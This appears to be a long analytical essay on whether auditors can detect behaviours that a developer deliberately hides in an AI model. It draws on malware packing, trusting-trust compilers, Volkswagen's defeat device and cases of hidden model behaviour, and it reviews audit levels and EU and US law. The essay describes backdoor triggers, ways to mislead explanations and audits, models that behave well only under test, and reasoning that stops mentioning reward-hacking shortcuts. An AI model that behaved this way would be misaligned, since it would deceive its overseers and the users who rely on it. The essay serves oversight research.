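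Limits also do little when the harm lies in something the program is supposed to do. The bank can remove a loan model's internet connection and access to other files, since the model needs neither. But the firm's rule would still work, because it acts only through the word "approve", which the bank bought the model to produce. The bank could have an employee check every approval of an applicant with no income. That would stop the firm's customers even if nobody learned about the 17, though it would take some staff time and delay a few loans.

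### Why disguise is weak evidence of guilt

The most common way to disguise a program is packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide their code from scanners, but honest companies also use them to make downloads smaller or protect trade secrets, so blocking every packed program without analysing it would also block legitimate software.

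In the downloads that Rahbarinia and colleagues studied, 58 per cent of the malicious files and 54 per cent of the harmless ones were packed. More than half of the 69 packers they identified appeared in both groups. If one file in 100 is malicious, learning that a file is packed raises the probability that it is malicious from 1 per cent to about 1.07 per cent.

Other counts show a larger gap. In samples that a security company collected over three later years, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75 per cent of malware and in up to 50 per cent of harmless programs. Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* reports that 37 per cent of malware and 6 per cent of harmless programs unpack themselves when they run. The definition of packing probably explains part of the difference, since the 2014 figures include common installer software. But even with rates of 37 and 6 per cent, if one file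 in 100 were malicious, a packed file would have only about a 6 per cent chance of being malicious.

Antivirus products have treated packing as a sign of malware, even in harmless programs. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these, 564 (92 per cent) were each flagged by more than ten products.

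Machine-learning detectors can pick up this bias from their training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on harmless programs from one group of packers and malicious programs from another. It learned to label anything from the first group harmless and anything from the second malicious, whatever the program did. False alarms can also spread from one product to another, because researchers often use the verdicts of existing products to label training examples for new ones. An auditor who trained a detector on models that earlier audits had rejected would run the same risk.

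Detecting packing more accurately doesn't reveal what a packed file contains. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) describes a language model that learns to tell real machine instructions from packed data. It performed well on more than 37,000 samples, and an analyst can use it to decide which files to unpack first.

### Checking where a program came from

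Some checks test a program's origin rather than its behaviour. With code signing, a publisher uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to a file. Anyone can then verify that the holder of that key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

A digital signature is weak evidence that a file is safe. In the 2014 downloads, 66 per cent of the malicious files were signed, compared with 30.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Rahbarinia and colleagues suggest that malware distributors sign their files to look respectable. Still, a signature gives analysts a name to investigate. The researchers combined signers' names with other simple facts about each download, and the resulting rules more than tripled the number of files they could classify.

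The bank could use a signature to verify that it runs the same model the auditor examined, but not that the firm was honest when it signed.

A publisher can also release a program's source code, the text that programmers write, so that outsiders can read it. But computers run machine instructions, which a program called a compiler produces from that text. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a rigged compiler could add a secret way to log in whenever it translated the login program. It could also add the code that does this to any new version of itself, so neither program's source code would contain any trace of it.

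According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on a real system, and the victim never noticed. Inspecting the machine instructions didn't help, because he had rigged the inspection tool as well. Thompson concluded in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An auditor who records the loan model's activations with software from the firm takes a similar risk.

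Cohen proposed one way out, which was to write a new compiler so unlike the old one that the rigged version wouldn't recognise it. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that doesn't require anyone to write a new compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code s, and take a second, unrelated compiler T. Write C(s, X) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The tester compiles the source twice:

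B₁ = C(s, T)

B₂ = C(s, B₁)

B₁ will usually differ from A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if T works properly, B₁ does what the source code specifies. When B₁ compiles s, its output, B₂, should therefore be the same file that an untampered A would produce. If A is untampered and was produced by compiling s with A, then B₂ and A match bit for bit. If they don't match, either the tester has failed to reproduce the original conditions or A contains something that isn't in its source.

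The compiler T may have faults, as long as they don't affect this compilation and T doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler formally proved that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

The comparison only works if compiling the same source twice under the same conditions gives identical files. Software projects working towards "reproducible builds" try to guarantee this for ordinary programs by removing accidental differences, such as the time of compilation. Several people can then build a program independently and check that their files match the one the publisher distributes. If an attacker tampers with one build machine, the file it produces won't match the others.

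All of this moves the inspection from the finished program to its source, which people can read. For a model, the nearest equivalent of source code is the training data, the training program and the random numbers used in training. Repeating the training is far more expensive than compiling a program. Even if it reproduced the model exactly, the auditor would still have to search a huge collection of examples, in which a few thousand loans ending in 17 might look ordinary.

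### AI systems that take programs apart

If a patient analyst can nearly always work out what a disguised program does, then the main limit is analysts' time, and AI can do the slow work with little human effort. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) introduced a system that reverse engineers a file without any hints about its origin or purpose. The system maps the order in which parts of the program can run, then has a language model examine the parts one at a time with the tools that human analysts use. It logs each finding, and a separate tool checks the claims in the final report against this log and statements from human experts. In one report, the system claimed that a piece of code was a defence against analysis, and the tool marked the claim as unsupported.

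| Files in the test | Malicious files caught | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Flagged files that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automatic tools couldn't classify | 26% | 4% | 89% |

The second test is the better guide to how the system would do against a determined opponent, because the easy cases had already dropped out. The system missed about three-quarters of the malware in that test. As with detectors for backdoored models, the 89 per cent figure depends on the mix of files, and would fall to about 6 per cent if only one file in 100 were malicious.

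These results come from language models available in 2025. The models of late 2026 are much better at long technical tasks, so a similar system built today would probably catch more, though malware writers can use the same models to produce new disguises. Microsoft points out that no program can automatically confirm whether a verdict is right, and better models don't change that. A model that writes software can test its code, but in malware analysis the final check is still an expert's opinion.

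The log may be the part most worth copying for audits of AI models. Because it ties each claim to its evidence, auditors can more easily notice when an AI agent loses evidence in its summaries, as happened in the sabotage audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an accused firm can respond to specific claims and evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Machine instructions have exact meanings, so an analyst who has unpacked a program can follow it step by step and describe what each step does, such as comparing two dates or deleting a file. A model contains no readable source code to unpack, and an auditor who has recorded every activation still has to work out what the numbers represent. The confidence that Schrittwieser and colleagues place in patient analysts therefore doesn't carry over to models, at least with today's tools.

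A bank can ban packed software, but every model it could buy is hard to understand, so a similar ban on models would exclude all of them. Unreadable weights are even weaker evidence of wrongdoing than packing is.

Antivirus companies also have far more practice than auditors of AI models. They see hundreds of thousands of new files a day, many from families they already know, and they learn from each attack they catch. Auditors of AI models have mostly had to plant the behaviours they practise finding. Harmful programs also often do things that few honest programs do. For example, one of the files that Project Ire correctly identified as malicious contained a function that finds and shuts down antivirus software. The most harmful thing the loan model does is approve a loan, which honest loan models also do.

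In other respects the auditor is better off. An antivirus company usually has only the file, and its author may be anonymous and in another country. The bank knows who built its model and can require the firm by contract to hand over its training data and records. A court may be able to order the same. An honest software company might have good reasons to pack a program it sells to the public, but it would have much less reason to refuse to show the original to a paying customer under a confidentiality agreement.

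The firm also has something to lose. Let p be the chance that somebody catches it, G its gain if nobody does, and L its loss if somebody does. Cheating pays on average only if

(1 − p)G > pL

An anonymous malware author loses almost nothing if caught (L is close to zero), so cheating is worthwhile even if defenders catch most attempts. If the firm's loss were about three times its gain, cheating would be unprofitable even if the audit did no better than Project Ire did on the hard files (p = 0.26). Lost contracts, fines and prison sentences could easily add up to a loss that large.

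The firm's risk of being caught also grows over time, because the bank can keep the model and examine it again whenever better tools appear. If five successive audits each had an independent 26 per cent chance of finding the rule, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one found it. Malware analysts can also return to old files, but the author may be gone by then, whereas the bank would still know where to find the firm.

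This reasoning assumes that the firm can't test its disguised model against the auditor's tools beforehand. If it can, p may be close to zero, and repeating the same audit would add little. The firm would then be at more risk from things it can't test against, such as a new tool, a demand for its training records, or an employee who reveals the deception.

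## Recorded cases: Volkswagen's emissions software and deployed AI models

For at least six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran cleanly during official emissions tests but broke the legal limit on ordinary roads. Software in the engine controls switched between the two modes, and the official test had almost no chance of revealing this. The test rules are public and fix the car's speed at every moment, so Volkswagen could check its cars against the inspectors' methods as often as it liked.

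### Three diesel cars on the road

Regulators in the US and Europe measured exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, which holds a car in place while its wheels turn. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how clean European diesel cars sold in the US were outside the laboratory. The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 under an award of about $69,000, and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides from West Virginia University (2019).

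Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna worked on the university's report, published in May 2014. The engineers had driven the three cars over set routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and two of the cars were tested in California's own laboratory.

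Both Volkswagens met the US standard for nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant, in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW stayed near or below the standard on most routes, so a diesel car could evidently meet the standard on the road.

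Some difference between road and laboratory emissions is normal. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Dan Carder, who runs the university's emissions centre, said that a trip average three or four times the laboratory figure would not surprise the testers. A larger study by ICCT (2014), covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, found that road emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. A carmaker could therefore explain a gap without admitting wrongdoing, as Volkswagen tried to do.

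According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) notice of violation of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen then blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix the problems, but California tested the repaired cars and found little improvement. The company admitted to the software only when it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

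Volkswagen was exposed because its cars' emissions in use didn't match their test results. The company confessed under threat of losing sales, so regulators didn't need to find the switch in the code.

### Finding the switch in the firmware

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later explained how the software worked. They analysed the firmware (the software stored in a device) from an engine control unit that Bosch made for many diesel cars. They got many of the files from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. They also had Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts trade online because they help with tuning engines.

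Those documents called the switch the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. The switch compared the car's progress with the profiles of known emissions tests and kept the car in its clean mode until it could rule out a test. An auditor who trusts the label on a sparse autoencoder feature could be misled like a reader who trusted that name.

Once the researchers understood the switch, they wrote a program to look for it in other firmware. The program found potential defeat devices (the legal term for such mechanisms) in 406 of 926 files, over a span of eight years. The earliest file with test-profile matching dates from May 2007. Reading code therefore worked very well on a large scale, but only after somebody knew what to look for.

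They also found a previously unknown device in the Fiat 500X that relied on a timer. Here too, road tests had already shown suspiciously high emissions, and European authorities were investigating the manufacturer before the code confirmed the suspicion and explained the emissions.

Bosch wrote the code, and Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the carmakers had written any of it. The carmakers switched it on by setting constants, the adjustable numbers that fit the software to each model of car. An inspector who received the code without the constants couldn't have told whether a particular car cheated. The loan auditor would be in the same position if the firm gave her its network's design but withheld the weights.

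An inspector with full access but no road data might have found the switch in 2009, since the documents described it in detail. But one of the manuals ran to more than 8,000 pages, and a modern car can contain 100 million lines of code. Inspectors would also have had to ask why a function about acoustics affected so many parts of emissions control. Contag and colleagues call their work a first step towards checking software when the manufacturer is an adversary, and they don't claim that their tools would find every such device.

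### Penalties and road tests

In January 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The year before, the company had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion with owners and regulators. American courts sent two of its employees to prison, one for 40 months and one for seven years. In the 1990s, General Motors had paid only $11 million over some Cadillacs that exceeded pollution limits when the air conditioning was on. The official test was always run with it off.

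According to Contag and colleagues, regulators have to use such fines to make cheating expensive because inspectors can hardly ever catch a defeat device at work. The fines evidently didn't deter Volkswagen, perhaps because its managers thought the chance of discovery was close to zero. In the condition from the previous section, (1 − p)G > pL, even an enormous loss L hardly matters if the cheat believes that p is tiny.

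Regulators then raised p. A week after its notice, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they couldn't predict. From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which allowed for the normal gap between laboratory and road emissions. A European working group was already preparing road tests before the scandal, as the ICCT mentioned in October 2014.

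In a UC San Diego news release, Kirill Levchenko, who worked on the firmware study, argued for road tests: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

### The same comparison for a loan model

The bank can also use its own records to compare the model's approvals in testing with its approvals in use. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 applicants have no income, and a model that hasn't been tampered with approves 1 per cent of them. If 100 of the 2,000 bought the firm's secret, the model approves those 100 and about 19 others, or 6 per cent. The bank's overall approval rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. But someone who compares the rates in testing and in use for people with no income would see a sixfold difference, and a list of the 119 approvals would show about 100 amounts ending in 17.

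This is still harder than catching Volkswagen. Its cars polluted unless conditions matched a test, so measuring emissions on almost any road trip would expose the cheating. The loan model misbehaves only on marked applications, and the bank has to look at the right group of applicants. If the firm sold its secret only to people with modest incomes, whom models without the hidden behaviour often approve anyway, the difference would be much smaller.

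The closer AI equivalent of Volkswagen's software would be a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". It can arise unintentionally, and it is one reason to study models in real use as well as in the laboratory.

### The public record on AI

As of 5 December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a developer hiding a model's behaviour from an interpretability audit. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because outsiders have carried out few such audits and a successful deception would leave no public record. Volkswagen's cheating had been going on for years by 2013, and there was no public record of it then.

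The nearest public case involves Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place in April 2025 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by having people compare their answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. Its announcement did mention an experimental version, so this was poor disclosure more than concealment. The released model ranked far lower when LMArena tested it, so the difference could be found without looking inside either version.

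### DeepSeek's insecure code

One behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks more like a backdoor. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote worse code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the effect.

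With no such mention, 19 per cent of the model's programs had serious security flaws. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent, although the location had nothing to do with the task. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It often planned a full answer in its written reasoning before refusing.

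CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow official political values, and training a model to do so might give it negative associations with certain words, which could then affect unrelated work. This explanation is plausible because, in other experiments, training models in one kind of bad behaviour has made them behave badly in general. Chance may also account for part of the largest increase, since CrowdStrike tried many combinations of words.

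The size of the effect doesn't establish whether it was deliberate. A saboteur who wanted reliable results would probably aim for more than 8 extra flawed programs in 100, but a small effect is easier to miss. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent at the usual significance level, a customer would need to check about 400 programs of each kind. Examining the model's internals might reveal how the word "Tibet" affects the code, but would be much less likely to reveal whether anyone intended the effect.

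Two months earlier, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own evaluation, which found DeepSeek's models less secure than leading American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

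These weaknesses in the models' safeguards are serious, but the evaluation didn't establish that DeepSeek had planted a hidden behaviour. It measured how the models responded to prompts. The Center also had a stake in the comparison, because part of its job is to promote American AI.

### Google's misapplied penalty

A developer can also hide a behaviour from its own monitors by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

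Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

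If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled:

(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a great improvement while the problem got worse.

In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run, however, and not part of any model that Google released. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

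The episode shows that training can remove the sign a monitor relies on while leaving the behaviour in place, even when nobody intends it. The sign in this case was in the model's written reasoning, not its activations, so an interpretability tool such as a probe might still have found the shortcuts. If an auditor found that a model's reasoning no longer mentioned a certain behaviour, a dishonest developer could claim that a penalty had been applied to the reasoning by mistake, and the auditor would need the training records to check.

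### Developers looking inside their own models

Some developers already use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic's system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the company's first to include such tests. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and the researchers worried that this evaluation awareness might explain its good behaviour.

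Researchers gave the model scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and used steering to suppress the directions that separated test-like prompts from realistic ones. Suppressing some of these directions made the model misbehave more often, though mostly still less than earlier Claude models. Ordinary testing had therefore made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. The experiment resembles disconnecting Volkswagen's test detector while the car is still on the dynamometer. Regulators couldn't do that because they didn't know the detector existed.

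Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, describes a case closer to the search for a hidden behaviour. The model received search results that included invented, unflattering news about Anthropic, and left the news out of its answer. The researchers noticed this first, and then found that features associated with concealing information had been active at the time, which helped them understand the omission.

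These are real uses of the tools on leading models, but the developer chose the tools, ran them and decided what to publish. The results therefore give little reassurance to a customer who worries that the developer itself is hiding something. Auditing games at least separate the people who build a model from those who inspect it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", which takes up less than a page according to the contents list. The argument that severe, pervasive and unintended misalignment is very unlikely takes up twelve pages. A backdoor is an extreme case of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and the report lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

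### Evidence that the public couldn't see

The same report shows how much a reader's view can depend on what a company leaves out. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, a fuller version than it gave the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set out METR's conclusions in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

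Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

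The withheld material thus worsened METR's view of a safeguard but didn't change its overall conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its tests without examining the models' weights or activations.

The difference between the two versions is clearer in the part of the report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version had a central estimate just under 2 and added that the company had plausibly passed that mark. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower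 figure, such as 1.3.

This mattered because the company had set an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July.

For a separate assessment in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely.

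None of this amounts to hiding a behaviour from auditors, since METR saw the evidence and could say that the public hadn't. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review altogether, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell whether important parts are missing.

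## What laws and audit agreements let an auditor see

METR could tell readers what was missing from Anthropic's public reports because Anthropic had agreed to show METR more than it published. Anthropic has since described giving a METR team "employee-like access". Such agreements are voluntary, and a developer with something to hide will be less willing to make them. The bank therefore needs contract terms, or a regulator legal powers, to inspect the places where evidence of a hidden rule might be.

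### Queries, weights and everything around the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the first full account of the levels of access an auditor can have. Its definition of white-box access lets the auditor train the model further as well as inspect its internals. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For the loan model, this might include a file of invented loans ending in 17. If the auditor could also interview staff, she might find the programmer who wrote that file.

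The auditing games make a clearer case for giving auditors training data and other surrounding material than for giving them the weights. Access to the training data determined the outcome of Anthropic's 2025 game, while the best tools in AuditBench only queried the model. The UK game on sandbagging showed that permission to train the model also matters.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum for any informative audit, because they work on every kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and give faithful evidence of how the system behaves in practice. When the developer is the adversary, that evidence is faithful only if the developer serves the auditor the same model it serves customers, and it covers only the inputs the auditor tried. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than queries. One likely case is a rule that affects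 one application in a thousand.

### Explanations from the other side

A developer might offer explanations of the model's decisions instead of access. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue that this can't work when the two sides have opposed interests. The developer wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. Even a simple decision usually has many defensible explanations, with no "ground truth" for choosing between them, so the developer can pick a convenient one without having to defeat any particular explanation method.

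To see how, suppose the loan model gives an applicant 2 points for each year at his address, 60 points for an amount ending in 17, and 1 point for each £1,000 of income. It approves anyone with more than 50 points. A man with no income, five years at his address and a request for £20,017 scores 70. A common way to explain a score is to compare the applicant with a reference applicant and list what each difference contributed:

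| Reference applicant | Points from address | Points from amount |
|---|---|---|
| No income, new address, asks for £20,000 | 10 | 60 |
| No income, new address, asks for £20,017 | 10 | 0 |

Using the second reference, the firm can truthfully report that the man's stable address was the only thing that raised his score. The reference applicant has no income and no history, yet scores 60, which is enough for a loan. An auditor would find that score suspicious, but she would have to know to ask for it.

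If the auditor has the weights, she can and should choose the method and the reference herself. The ambiguity remains, as it did for the tiny network with two correct circuits, but the developer can't exploit it as easily. She could also ignore explanations and test the model's behaviour, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* would allow. Finally, the developer can be punished for a misleading written explanation, provided that the law covers true statements that mislead as well as false ones.

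### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The levels differ in how much auditors see and how far they have to rely on the company to tell the truth about the rest.

| Level | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
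|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Answers from several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of logs, parts of the training data and interviews with staff, over several months | Long-running concealment, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
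| AAL-3 | All weights and training data, and any record, process or employee they ask for, over several years | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the auditors' own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All this, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Tricks that even well-funded designers of inspections haven't thought of | Several million dollars a year |

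Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all such companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An AAL-2 audit would check that the model under test is the one customers get, which would have caught the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. But auditors at this level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a clean report at either level provides little protection against a developer that deliberately hides a behaviour.

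AAL-3 would catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such a party and is modelled on arms control treaties. It requires several independently selected audit teams with no shared dependencies. Inspectors arrive unannounced, interview staff at short notice, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for revealing computing power that the company left out of its accounts, and specialists try to defeat the inspection system itself.

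Very little of that list involves interpreting the model. This is sensible, since some backdoors leave no detectable trace in the weights, but it means the highest level, AAL-4, depends on evidence about how the company made and ran the model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

### The European Union

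The strongest powers now in force are European. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model that the loan firm might have started from. (Credit-scoring systems fall under separate rules for high-risk uses.)

*Article 91* in the European Commission's text of the Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. This can include training data and logs. *Article 92* also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate an EU-wide risk.

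The Act mentions access through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves open whether a provider must hand over its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, settles this by allowing the Commission to ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so handing over deliberately scrambled weights would probably break this rule.

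The same regulation lets the Commission make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so a developer has less chance to learn which tests its model must pass. The Commission also chooses the outside experts and looks at any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

These articles do not make a hidden behaviour an offence in itself, but the Commission can fine a provider for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider whose model poses a systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, so a dangerous planted behaviour could break that duty.

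What a developer has to disclose therefore depends on what the Commission asks. If it asks for a description of the training data, a developer may be able to leave a lot out without lying. If it asks whether anyone deliberately trained the model to do something that the documentation doesn't mention, a developer that did so has to admit it or lie. If the developer lies, the Commission could fine it using an email or a witness as evidence, even if no tool ever found the behaviour in the weights.

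Time limits also matter, because the best chance of finding a well-hidden behaviour may come years later, with better tools. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the misconduct or, if the misconduct is continuing, the day it ends. A new step in the investigation, such as a request for access, restarts the five years, but the total can't normally exceed ten. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it finds that misleading information influenced its decision.

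Companies can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The chapter makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company picks the evaluator, so the code is more useful to a developer that wants a second opinion than to a regulator that suspects the developer.

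### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives auditors no right to see anything. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model. They must disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They also send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

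So a developer hiding a behaviour would hand over only documents it had written. ZwillGen notes that it could redact the published ones to protect trade secrets or security. But it would commit an offence by making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. DLA Piper (2025) also lists protections for whistleblowers, who may be the state's best source of information about deliberate deception.

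In SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A rigged loan model would cause far less harm than that, so the bank would have to rely on its contract and ordinary fraud law. Even for serious cases the fine is small, at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

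The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the bill's main difference from the laws in California and New York.

### Two federal bills

In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would make audits compulsory across the United States. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September. The largest developers would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce and give it access to any unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The text doesn't mention weights, but "systems" presumably includes them.

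The developer would choose which licensed auditor to use, but two provisions would limit the damage from this. Auditors would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't veto it, as Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. An auditor could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. That risk would give the auditor a reason to look hard even if the developer was a valued customer.

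The bill also forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its public report on a model. This wording would cover the true but misleading explanation of the £20,017 loan if the Act applied to loan models.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft. *Politico* published it on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it.

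Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the evaluators' findings. Hashim does credit the draft with better rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

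The two bills also differ on whose control a model might escape. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control of such developer or a user". Anthropic's draft, as *Politico* describes it, covers a model that evades "its developer's controls". A model that hides a behaviour on its developer's orders is under the developer's control, so it would fall outside that part of the draft, however much it harmed its users. Another part could still apply if the behaviour involved a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap elsewhere, because it lists deception as a "critical safety incident" only when a model deceives its developer.

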